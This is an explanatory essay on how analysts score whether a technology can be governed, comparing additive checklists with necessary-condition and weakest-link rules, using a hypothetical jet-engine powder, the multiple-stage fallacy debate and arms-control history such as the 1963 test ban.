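# Additive checklists and necessary conditions in scoring whether a technology can be governed

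## What it means to score a technology's governability

A technology's governability is the degree to which rules that actors follow can limit its development, spread or use. Before governments spend years negotiating limits on a new weapon or laboratory technique that looks dangerous, they want some idea of whether the limits would work. A governability verdict is an analyst's answer to that question, given as a yes or no or as a grade that ranks the technology against others.

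A new technology has no record of being governed, so analysts study older ones. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) collects the factors that made control easier or harder, from the leading military powers' attempts in the decades around 1900 to restrict poison gas, submarines and bombing from the air through the Cold War. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering for the same purpose. For guidance on limiting AI, *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the test-ban talks of the early 1960s.

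Analysts often score a technology's governability by picking out features that seem to have helped earlier efforts to govern technologies, rating the new technology on each, and combining the ratings into one judgement. That judgement can influence policy advice, as it did in Jonathan Tucker's 2012 book on emerging biological and chemical technologies. As Moodie explains in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, Tucker's team rated 14 technologies high, medium or low on five traits bearing on governability, and rated their risk of misuse separately. Only miniature devices for making chemicals rated high on both, and the book's closing chapter recommended that policymakers deal with them first.

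### Regimes and conditions

A regime is the set of agreed rules, formal or tacit, that limit a technology, together with any monitoring and enforcement. Lamberth and Scharre, for example, treat US and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs as a regime, though no formal agreement required it.

A condition is a feature of the technology, or of the politics around it, that is thought to help a regime succeed. One example is low military value. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to the much greater value of nuclear weapons to the states that have them.

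Three conditions matter most in what follows.

*Verifiability* is how well each party can tell whether the others are complying. The nuclear powers left underground explosions out of their 1963 test ban because they could not agree on how to police them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

*Actor numbers* means how many states or developers must comply for the regime to work. Cold War arms control often needed only two superpowers to agree. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that approach unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes.

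*Consensus* is how far the actors who matter agree that the technology should be limited and on how to limit it. Fallout from a larger-than-expected American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and by 1963 the negotiating powers had accepted ending radioactive contamination as a common goal.

A high score on any of the three favors the regime. A technology that only two states control therefore scores high on actor numbers, which can seem backwards at first because few actors are involved.

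### Two rules for combining the scores

Under an additive rule, the analyst sums or averages a technology's scores on the conditions and counts the technology as governable if the result reaches a pass mark. A high score on one condition can therefore make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

A necessary condition is one without which a governance regime does not succeed, however strong the other conditions are. Because scores come in degrees, the analyst also needs a floor, the lowest score at which a condition counts as met. When several conditions are necessary, each must reach its floor. The weakest-link rule is a convenient shorthand that takes the lowest score on any condition as the overall score.

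Dul's *Summary of NCA*, an introduction to a statistical method called Necessary Condition Analysis, contrasts two causal logics. In additive logic, several factors contribute to an outcome, and changing one can compensate for a low value on another. In necessity logic, Dul writes, "Other factors cannot compensate for the missing condition." Dul notes that most conventional theories and methods, including multiple regression, use additive logic. A researcher trained on those methods may well adopt an additive rule without considering the alternative.

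The British driving test combines an additive checklist with a necessary condition. According to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults, but one serious or dangerous fault means failure, even if the candidate makes no minor ones. An analyst could score a technology's governability in the same way, by setting minimums for one or two conditions and adding up the scores for the rest.

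### Necessary, sufficient, important

People use these three words loosely, and a good deal of the trouble with governability scores starts there.

Water and oxygen are necessary for human life but do not guarantee it, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*. A sufficient condition does guarantee its outcome. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the climate problem as a slow-moving crisis on which action remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific consensus. This suggests that agreement about the facts is not sufficient for a regime. The climate case does not show whether such agreement is necessary, because testing that would require looking at regimes that succeeded without it.

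On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to call one thing necessary for another is to claim that its absence is sufficient for the other's absence. If verifiability is necessary for a successful regime, then a regime without it will fail. Failing a necessary condition therefore shows that a technology can't be governed successfully, but meeting every condition on the list is only weak evidence that it can be, because other obstacles may remain. An additive score lacks this asymmetry, since its users read a high total as a good prospect and a low total as a poor one.

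An analyst can also mistake the direction of dependence. Suppose we will have a party if Audrey wins her race. The absence of a party is then evidence that she lost, but the party does not help her win. The encyclopedia uses such cases to separate a reason for thinking something true from a reason why it is true, and a governability verdict needs the latter. If every successful regime in a collection of cases enjoyed broad consensus, that might be because regimes cannot start without consensus or, just as plausibly, because a working regime wins people over. Lamberth and Scharre describe arms control as path dependent, and say the success of the campaign against land mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. If past regimes gained consensus only along the way, an analyst who marks a technology down for lacking it today has misread the cases.

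A necessary condition can still be unimportant. Political scientists have proposed many necessary conditions, and Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, set out measures of which ones matter, beginning with whether a condition is trivial. For example, states must be able to communicate to agree on limits, but they could also communicate in nearly all the failed cases, so this condition does little to distinguish successes from failures.

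A condition can also matter a great deal without being necessary. Simple rules are a likely example. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing use in some circumstances. Yet the American and Soviet missile treaties worked despite their many complicated provisions. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to other advantages, namely that only two parties had to agree and that the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. A defender of the additive rule would want to build on cases like this, where other strengths compensated for a weakness.

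### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose there is a powder that ruins jet engines. Only two countries know how to make it, so it scores 9 out of 10 for having few actors. Both governments want it banned and largely agree on the terms, so it scores 8 for consensus. But it can be made in a garage-sized workshop, and the work gives off nothing an outsider could detect, so it scores 1 for verifiability.

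The powder's average score is 6, so it is governable under the additive rule, which has a pass mark of 5. But its lowest score is 1, so it is ungovernable under the weakest-link rule, which has a floor of 3.

The rules also imply different remedies. If a year of diplomacy would raise consensus from 8 to 10, and the same year spent on sensors would raise verifiability from 1 to 3, either would raise the average to about 6.7. Under the weakest-link rule, only the sensors would raise the score, and the increase would change the verdict.

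| | Starting scores | After diplomacy | After sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor numbers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Consensus | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Verifiability | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average (pass mark 5) | 6: governable | 6.7: governable | 6.7: governable |
| Lowest score (floor 3) | 1: not governable | 1: not governable | 3: governable |

The split depends on where the analyst sets the pass mark and which conditions are considered necessary. If the pass mark had been 7, the powder would have failed under both rules from the start. The weakest-link rule treats all three conditions as necessary, but someone who thought only actor numbers were necessary would see no obstacle, because the powder scores 9 on that condition.

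Two analysts can accept every number in the first column and still give opposite verdicts because they disagree about how causes combine. They differ on whether a strong wish to ban something, shared by only two parties, can substitute for detection.

Other disputes are about the scores themselves, as many were in the test-ban talks. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no nuclear explosion could go unrecorded in other countries, so a ban needed no international control. Eisenhower replied in public that the largest tests would probably be detected but that the Soviet landmass could screen others. Both men reasoned as though detection made a ban safe, but they disagreed about how much detection was possible, which is a question for seismologists. By early 1963, as Daley recalls, a single number separated the two sides. According to the U.S. Department of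 State history, Moscow would allow no more than three on-site inspections a year and Washington would accept no fewer than seven, so in scoring terms they were arguing over the floor.

Scores can also differ because different people assign them. Moodie thought the ratings in Tucker's book had to be subjective, given the variety of factors involved, and wondered whether another equally expert group would have reached the same ones. Better measurement or more raters might settle that doubt, but they wouldn't settle which rule to use for combining the ratings into a score.

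Evidence can still bear on the choice of rule. If verifiability is necessary, every regime that scored well on everything else but badly on verifiability should have failed. A well-documented success among them would count heavily against the claim. Such cases need careful reading, because the condition concerns what the parties can see, not what the treaty provides for. The 1963 treaty makes no provision for international verification, as the NTI notes, but it was still verifiable because each party could watch the others with its own national means.

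Writers on the subject do not always commit to one rule. Lamberth and Scharre hold that arms control is more likely to succeed the more desirable and feasible it is, which sounds additive. In the same article, they hold that states could prohibit some military uses of AI provided that the rules were clear and states could verify one another's compliance, which is phrased as two necessary conditions. Anyone turning the article into a score would have to choose between the additive rule and the necessary conditions.

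### Governable by which regime, and for what?

Strictly, a governability score belongs to a technology under a particular regime with a particular goal, though so far the scores have been given to technologies alone. The same negotiators failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests but succeeded with a narrower one. The full ban was under discussion for eight years and failed mainly because of underground explosions. New American data had shown that the methods for telling these from earthquakes worked less well than experts had believed. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, accepted a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could detect violations. The three powers then negotiated the treaty within ten days. The regime had changed, while the physics of the bomb and the number of states negotiating had not.

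A technology's score depends just as much on the goal of governance. The low verifiability of underground tests hardly counted against the regime if the aim was to stop the three original parties from spreading fallout, but it was fatal if the aim was to end nuclear testing. How much the number of actors matters also depends on the goal. France and China did not sign, which left a large gap if the aim was to keep the air clean of every country's tests and a smaller one if it was a bargain between the superpowers and Britain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* lists several possible goals of governance, including preventing hostile use, controlling access to materials and knowledge, and promoting safe handling. A technology may do well on one of these and badly on another.

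Negotiators can sometimes make a technology easier to govern by changing what the rules cover. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, even though the worry was the nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to observe than what it carries. The drawback was that the limits also covered conventional missiles. A low score on a condition may therefore be a reason to redraw the rules before giving up on governing the technology. Readers can't tell which response a verdict supports unless it names the regime being assessed.

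Success is also a matter of degree. Lamberth and Scharre place the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective agreements, yet it has had violators. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked for a time and then collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House. An analyst who counts a regime that held for a decade as a success will find fewer conditions necessary than one who requires permanence, because a single success without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary.

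The evidence on which rule fits better comes from formal argument about sums and minimums, lists drawn from historical cases, tests for necessary conditions, a comparison of twenty-four weapon technologies, and the record of scoring rules in forecasting and country indices.

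## The logic of sums, minimums and products

Part of the choice between the rules is arithmetic and needs no historical cases. Suppose an analyst rates a technology on three conditions, with scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1, and wants to combine them into a single result. The table shows five ways to do this and applies each to the jet-engine powder, whose marks out of ten become 0.9 for actor numbers, 0.8 for consensus and 0.1 for verifiability. The average uses weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1 and are equal here.

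| Rule | Formula | Powder at the start | After diplomacy | After sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of x₁ × x₂ × x₃ | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | lowest of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Product | x₁ × x₂ × x₃ | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Logical AND | 1 if every score reaches its floor (here 0.3), otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

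With n conditions, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product. Taking the root puts the result back on the scale of the original scores.

The geometric mean lets high scores compensate for low ones, but less than the average does. Diplomacy and sensors raise the average equally, but sensors raise the geometric mean more because it depends on proportional changes. Sensors triple the verifiability score, while diplomacy raises the consensus score by only a quarter. The closer a score is to zero, the higher the others must be to compensate, and if any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the others.

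Logical AND gives a yes or no. In *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, the political scientists Goertz and Mahoney (2004) let a case belong partly to a category, with a score such as 0.25 or 0.75, and calculate AND by taking the minimum of the scores. The weakest-link rule therefore applies "all of these must hold" to conditions that come in degrees.

### Which rule is stricter

For any set of scores between 0 and 1, the results come in a fixed order:

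product ≤ minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ average

The product comes lowest because it is the lowest score multiplied by numbers no greater than 1. The geometric mean can't fall below the minimum because it would equal the minimum if every score were as low as the lowest, and higher scores can only raise it.

The last inequality follows from averaging the scores in pairs. Replacing two unequal scores with their average keeps their sum the same but increases their product. For example, 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09, while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Repeating this never lowers the geometric mean, and it brings all the scores toward the overall average, where the two means are equal. The geometric mean must therefore have started at or below the average.

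If an analyst uses the same cut-off for the lowest score and the average, a technology that passes the weakest-link rule also passes on its average.

The product needs its own cut-off because it shrinks as conditions are added. Ten conditions that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.35, although their minimum, geometric mean and average are all 0.9.

Analysts rarely use one cut-off for both rules, though. The floor is usually lower than the pass mark, so the weakest-link rule can pass a technology that the additive rule fails. With a floor of 0.4 and a pass mark of 0.5, for example, a technology that scores 0.45 on all three conditions fails the additive rule because its average is below the pass mark, but passes the weakest-link rule because every score is above the floor.

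A technology can clear every floor and still fail the additive rule only if the floor is below the pass mark. If the floor is at or above the pass mark, any technology that clears every floor must also have a passing average. When the floor is lower, the additive rule is more lenient toward technologies with one bad weakness and several strengths, and the weakest-link rule is more lenient toward technologies that are mediocre throughout. An analyst who chooses the weakest-link rule to be cautious should check whether the floor is below the pass mark.

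Goertz and Mahoney show how far the minimum and the average can differ on real cases. They scored eight historical episodes on the three features that the sociologist Theda Skocpol used to define a social revolution: revolts by a class from below, a transformed state and a transformed class structure. Japan scored 0.00, 1.00 and 0.25, so its minimum is 0.00 and its average is 0.42.

Changing the rule did not change the verdicts. France, Russia in 1917 and China scored 1.00 under both rules, and the other five cases stayed below one half. But it did change how well the cases fit Skocpol's theory, which, as Goertz and Mahoney reconstruct it, makes peasant revolt necessary for social revolution. Japan and England had no peasant revolts, so they fit the theory if each scores 0.00 as a social revolution and contradict it if each scores 0.42. The rule for scoring an outcome can therefore affect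 which conditions look necessary for it. The same would be true of scoring past governance regimes as partial successes.

### The floor inside a pass mark

The additive rule sets no explicit minimum scores for individual conditions, but a high enough pass mark creates them. Suppose a condition has weight w and the technology scores zero on it. Even with perfect scores on everything else, its total is only 1 − w. If the pass mark is higher than that, the technology can't pass, so the condition is necessary for passing.

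The same reasoning gives the size of the floor. Let f be the lowest score on the condition with which a technology can still reach the pass mark c. With every other score at 1, the total is w × f + (1 − w). Setting that equal to c gives

f = 1 − (1 − c) / w

With three equal weights, a technology that scores zero on one condition can total at most 1 − w, or two-thirds, so any pass mark above two-thirds makes all three conditions necessary. A pass mark of 0.75 requires at least 0.25 on each. A pass mark of 0.7 requires at least 0.1, which is exactly the powder's verifiability score, so the powder could have passed only with perfect scores for actor numbers and consensus.

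The table shows the hidden floor for lists of different lengths with equal weights.

| Pass mark | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | none |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | none | none |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Reading across a row shows that adding a condition can weaken the test. With three conditions and a pass mark of 0.75, a technology must score at least 0.25 on verifiability to pass. If an analyst adds a fourth condition, perhaps to be thorough, without raising the pass mark, that minimum disappears and a technology that nobody can verify may pass.

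Unequal weights in a sum can make some conditions necessary while allowing high scores elsewhere to make up for low scores on others. Suppose conditions are scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a pass mark of 0.6. The technology can pass only if the heaviest condition scores at least 0.2, but either of the other two can score zero if the remaining conditions score high enough.

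These floors are looser than the ones in a weakest-link rule. The floor of 0.25 applies only when the other two scores are perfect. If those are 0.8 each, the third has to reach 0.65 for the average to reach 0.75. The geometric mean also has hidden floors at any pass mark above zero. With three equal weights and a pass mark of 0.5, every condition must score at least 0.125 for a technology to pass.

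For yes-or-no answers, the rules differ only in how many yeses they require. With three questions, requiring three yeses is logical AND, requiring at least one is logical OR, and requiring at least two falls between them. Goertz and Mahoney give an example of an intermediate rule from research on the 1920s. A country counted as a welfare state if it had adopted at least three of four classic programs, such as old-age pensions and health insurance, so no single program was necessary.

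So a dispute over whether to add can be a dispute over where to set the pass mark. But the arithmetic shows only what a verdict depends on. Raising the pass mark makes verifiability necessary for a good score, but it doesn't show whether regimes without verifiability actually fail.

### Scores as probabilities

So far the scores have measured degree. A verifiability score of 0.7, for example, might mean that monitors would catch about seven violations in ten. An analyst could also use 0.7 to mean a 70 percent chance that monitoring will be good enough. Scores that give the probability of a condition reaching its floor combine by different rules.

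Suppose three conditions are jointly necessary and each has a 0.7 chance of holding. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds does not change the chances of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

If the three conditions are related, the probability that all of them hold can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. Each condition fails in 30 of 100 equally likely futures. If all the failures fall in the same 30 futures, the three conditions hold together in the other 70. If the failures never overlap, they cover 90 futures, and the conditions hold together in the other 10.

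The chance that several conditions all hold can't exceed the lowest of their probabilities. It also can't fall below 1 minus the sum of their chances of failing, or below zero if that sum is more than 1. If the powder's scores were probabilities, the chance that all three conditions hold would be between 0 and 0.1.

The minimum is therefore the highest possible estimate of the joint probability, although it looks severe as a way of combining degrees. The average is the expected share of the conditions that will hold, not the chance that all of them will. The expected number of conditions the powder will meet is 1.8 out of three, but the chance that it will meet them all is at most one in ten.

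Independence is a poor default assumption for the conditions of governability. States that agree on a ban are probably more willing to admit inspectors, which would make consensus and verifiability positively correlated. But a vague rule might win agreement because nobody can check it, and that would make the correlation negative. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities, say 0.7 for each, ignores both possibilities. Even a correct joint probability is only an upper limit on the chance that a regime will work, because meeting the necessary conditions doesn't guarantee success.

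### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying also has critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls the habit of multiplying the probabilities of many steps together the "multiple-stage fallacy." His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver argued in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass through six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chances at 75 percent.

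The entry criticizes what Silver's stages implied for the later part of the race. With two stages left, his numbers gave Trump a 25 percent chance, while the market price implied something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance at the convention. The entry grants that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015, and a surprising result doesn't show that a forecast was bad.

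The overall forecast could have been right even if the estimates for each stage were wrong. If Trump really had a 72 percent chance of clearing the last two stages once he reached them, an overall forecast of 2 percent only required his chance of clearing each of the first four to be about 38 percent, lower than Silver said.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes in full Yudkowsky's three objections to multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. First, the probability for each stage should be conditional on all the earlier stages having gone well, and people find it hard to revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine those successes. Second, there may be other routes to the outcome, in which case some of the listed stages needn't happen. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the product toward zero, and a skeptic with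 a motive will list more of them. Yudkowsky advises giving up the method altogether.

Multiplying probabilities can make a technology look harder to govern than it is. Three independent conditions at 0.7 each give 0.34, six give 0.12 and ten give 0.03. An analyst could make almost any regime look hopeless by splitting "verifiability" into detecting, attributing, reporting and proving a violation, and giving each part a cautious 0.7. The later steps should have higher probabilities, because proof is much more likely once monitors have detected, traced and reported a violation.

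Yudkowsky had singled out the blogger jefftk's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Jefftk replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained, that he saw no significant alternative route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be favorable. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version had put a 75 percent chance on failure for miscellaneous "other" reasons.

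His broader defense is that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this does much better than guessing the final rate. In a sales funnel, the rate for each step comes from counting the customers who reached it, so the rates are already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has counts like that for a new technology, so the analyst has to imagine a world in which, say, the major powers have already agreed on terms, and then judge how likely they would be to accept inspections.

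*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) notes that people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain, which makes them too hopeful. By contrast, the post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with only 75 percent confidence, that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers. Neither claim comes with a count of forecasts. As jefftk points out, Yudkowsky offered two examples, and it would take many more to tell whether the method usually helps or hurts.

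The probability that A, B and C all happen is always the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given A and B. Yudkowsky accepts this formula but objects to the numbers people put into it and to lists of steps that aren't all required. Someone who doesn't multiply still needs another way to judge how likely the steps are to all succeed.

### What each rule assumes about causes

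An analyst who averages the scores assumes that each condition contributes independently of the others. Raising verifiability by 0.1 adds 0.033 to an equally weighted average of three scores, whether consensus is complete or absent. With a product, the gain depends on the other scores. It is 0.072 when the score for actor numbers is 0.9 and the score for consensus is 0.8, and zero when consensus is zero. With a minimum, raising verifiability helps only while it is the lowest score.

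In *A Tale of Two Cultures*, Mahoney and Goertz (2006) connect assumptions like these to two research traditions in political science. Quantitative researchers usually ask how much a cause changes an outcome on average across a large population. Their standard model is a weighted sum, and in some versions the outcome should occur, on average, once the sum passes a threshold. An additive governability score has the same form. Mahoney and Goertz point out that thousands if not millions of combinations could push such a sum past the threshold.

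Qualitative researchers more often start from particular outcomes, such as the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and ask what produced them. They tend to think in terms of necessary and sufficient causes and look for a few routes to the outcome. In an example from Mahoney and Goertz, the outcome occurs if A and B are present and C is absent, or if A, C, D and E are all present. A is necessary because it appears in both routes. C blocks one route and is required for the other, so its average effect is not a useful thing to estimate.

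The traditions can misread each other's claims. Mahoney and Goertz imagine a statistician translating "X is necessary for Y" into "X is positively associated with Y," which is a different hypothesis. A regression that multiplies two variables doesn't capture necessity either. They call logical AND "a first cousin of multiplication," but good statistical practice also includes a separate term for each variable. A case that entirely lacks one condition can therefore still get credit for the other, so one condition can again compensate for the absence of the other.

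The difference between a necessary condition and an average effect matters when an analyst applies old lessons to a new technology. A condition that is necessary in a whole population of cases must also be necessary in every part of it. An average effect may not hold in every part, so verifiability could help regimes on average but make no difference, or even do harm, for some class of technologies.

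The necessary-condition rule has this advantage only when moving from a population to something inside it. Mahoney and Goertz find qualitative claims more fragile in the other direction, because each added case has a good chance of forcing a change in the theory. An analyst who has studied a handful of arms treaties and turns to a new technology is adding a case, and it is uncertain whether that technology belongs to the same population as the treaties. A necessity claim that fits every past case may therefore not apply to the new one.

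Mahoney and Goertz don't rank the traditions and think each suits its own goals. Many quantitative researchers doubt that social outcomes have necessary causes, partly because the idea seems to allow no exceptions. Mahoney and Goertz answer that researchers can now test claims about necessary causes using scores that vary by degree and allowing for exceptions. A later section covers these methods.

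A single theory can also use both logics. The chapter *Theory*, in Dul's guide to Necessary Condition Analysis, describes "embedded" theories, in which all the factors contribute to the outcome on average and some are also necessary. In one study of why people adopt new technology, a product's perceived usefulness and ease of use both raised acceptance and were both necessary for it.

### Conditions that can stand in for one another

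Yudkowsky's complaint about alternative routes applies to any list of necessary conditions. A condition can look necessary only because the analyst has described it too narrowly.

Goertz and Mahoney deal with this by sorting causes into two levels. Their example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In their simplified version of her theory, a lasting institution needs both monitoring and sanctions. Monitoring can come from the members themselves or from a paid agent, and sanctions can come from the institution's officials or from paid police. No single means is necessary, but each of the two functions is. As a formula, with AND as the minimum and OR as the maximum, the institution's score is

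min( max(members, agents), max(officials, police) )

The necessity claim is more theirs than Ostrom's. In the passage they quote, she says only that *most* robust regimes have clear monitoring and graduated sanctions.

Scoring substitutes as separate conditions can change a verdict. In the powder example, suppose there are three ways to catch a cheat. On-site inspection and satellites each score 0.1, and workers who might inform on their employers score 0.6. Any one of them would be enough, so verifiability should score 0.6, which raises the powder's lowest score from 0.1 to 0.6. An analyst who listed the three methods as separate conditions would still find a minimum of 0.1 and call the powder ungovernable. The average would also fall, from 0.77 with one verifiability score to 0.5 with three.

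The maximum is only one way of pooling substitutes, and it gives no credit for backups, so two methods that score 0.5 each score 0.5 together. If the scores are independent probabilities, the chance that at least one method works is 0.75. Goertz and Mahoney give a third formula, for concepts that require several features from a longer list. It adds the scores up to a limit of 1, so two scores of 0.5 give 1. Adding seems most defensible for different ways of doing the same job. Two partly reliable detection methods plausibly make up for each other's gaps, but it is harder to explain how having few actors could make up for being unable to see what any of them is doing.

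Probabilities for substitutes can mislead in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's stages. An optimist can raise the estimate by adding methods, just as a skeptic can lower it by adding stages. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this problem for cases in which any one of several events is enough. If three independent methods each have a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.66, and with ten methods it is 0.97. If the methods tend to fail together, the chance could be as low as 0.3.

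Substitutes also affect what counts as evidence. Critics of Skocpol's theory looked for a direct link between international pressure and social revolution. Goertz and Mahoney object that a weak link is hardly evidence against her theory, since pressure was only one of several possible causes of state breakdown. Similarly, a weak link between on-site inspections and successful treaties would be weak evidence about verifiability, because some parties could rely on satellites or seismometers instead.

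When a researcher finds a counterexample to a necessary condition, they can widen the concept or narrow the set of cases. Dul's chapter illustrates widening with an apple pie. Neither green apples nor red apples are necessary for one, but apples are. The claim "Understanding English is necessary for reading this book" fails for someone with a translation, but it holds if the cases are narrowed to readers of the original.

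An analyst can legitimately broaden a proposed necessary condition to fit a counterexample, but doing so weakens the claim. The test ban of 1963 worked without international inspectors, so inspection by an international body is not necessary. The broader condition "some way for each party to see violations" fits that case. "Some reason for each party to believe that the others are complying" would fit almost any case, including treaties that rested on trust alone, so an analyst could not use it to tell a governable technology from an ungovernable one.

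## Checklists drawn from historical cases

Before combining scores, an analyst has to decide which conditions to score. Most lists of conditions come from the history of weapons control. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) is a longer study than their 2023 article. They started from two existing lists and revised them after looking at past successes and failures, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties.

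Law professors Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof wrote the earlier lists. Watts names six criteria that affect whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation. Crootof names eight factors and considers only outright bans. The table sorts the items from their lists and the revised list by whether they favor or hinder regulation.

| List | Makes control more likely | Makes control less likely | Could go either way |
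|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | Notoriety | Effectiveness; wide deployment; wounds that medics can already treat | Novelty; disruption of the social or military order |
| Crootof | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate harm; a narrow, clear ban; an existing treaty; public pressure; support from many countries and from the ones that matter | Military usefulness; being the only means to some end | None |
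| Scharre and Lamberth | Horribleness; clear limits; ability to comply; ability to verify; few countries needed; earlier success with a similar weapon | Military value | A technology that is still emerging |

As Scharre and Lamberth describe them, Watts's and Crootof's lists include no rule for combining the factors. Both writers treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor, which amounts to giving it the largest weight. Crootof calls public opinion "far from decisive," which suggests a small weight. Counting her factors equally would ignore these differences.

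Counting checklist items would also penalize some weapons twice for the same weakness. Crootof lists military usefulness and uniqueness separately, and nuclear weapons do badly on both. Splitting one weakness into two items lowers a sum or an average but doesn't change the minimum.

Another problem is that some items, such as novelty, can make a technology either easier or harder to govern. Countries tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new, but they resisted rules for submarines when those were new. A scorer has to decide whether novelty helps or hinders regulation before scoring it, and Watts's record does not show which it does.

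### Tendencies and requirements in one study

Scharre and Lamberth group their conditions into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. Feasibility covers whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply and verify one another's compliance, and how many states must take part.

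The 2023 article mixes statements of degree with statements of requirement, and the 2022 study does so at greater length. Arms control has "the best chance of success" when desirability and feasibility are both high, and feasibility increases as the number of countries needed falls. An additive rule could accommodate both of these statements, but not the claims that clarity is an "essential ingredient" and that lines between what is and isn't permitted "must exist" for arms control to succeed.

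Some of the strongest claims give necessary conditions for limiting a single class of weapon. Bans on extending warfare to new places, such as the moon or Antarctica, have succeeded "only when" the rule had a clear focal point and weapons there had little military value. Limits on weapons that are hard to use without harming civilians have succeeded only when states banned the weapon entirely. Treaties on weapons that threaten stability, such as missile defenses, have succeeded particularly where few countries had to cooperate, which is a weaker claim.

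An additive checklist is compatible with necessary conditions if the conditions sit on two levels, as in Goertz and Mahoney's version of Ostrom's theory. Within desirability, a weapon's horribleness can outweigh its military value. Within feasibility, having only two parties can make up for complicated rules, as it did in the missile treaties. It seems doubtful that strength under one heading can make up for weakness under the other, since Scharre and Lamberth note that states have sometimes wanted limits that proved infeasible, and those attempts failed. A score that follows this reasoning would average the conditions under each heading and take the lower average. Scharre and Lamberth do not propose such a formula.

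The formula counts the jet-engine powder as governable despite its score of 1 for verifiability. If its consensus score of 8 is used as the measure of desirability, its feasibility score is lower, at 5, the average of 9 for actor numbers and 1 for verifiability. That clears the floor of 3. But Scharre and Lamberth also call states' ability to observe compliance "the essential element," and a separate floor for verifiability would reject the powder. Sorting the conditions into two groups therefore leaves the original dispute unresolved within the feasibility group, where a high score on one condition can still offset a low score on another.

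### Which requirements survive the cases

A success without a condition refutes the claim that the condition is necessary, but a failure without it only weakly supports that claim, because something else may have caused the failure. The pair's two studies discuss cases of both kinds.

| Case | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) | Formal inspections | Largely successful |
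| American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs | A formal agreement | Both sides held back |
| Australia Group controls on exports for chemical and biological weapons (1985) | Legal force | States complied |
| British and German restraint in bombing cities, 1939–40 | Reliable control over where bombs fell | Collapsed |
| Rules requiring submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, First World War | A safe way for submarine crews to comply | Collapsed |

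If the mine and cluster-munition bans count as successes, they show that a regime can succeed without formal inspections. Scharre and Lamberth judge them largely successful. Crootof, whom they quote, thinks it would be difficult to call a ban successful if most states had ratified it but the states that produce or use the weapon had not. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so by her standard the bans may not be successes. In that case, they would not be evidence on whether inspections are necessary.

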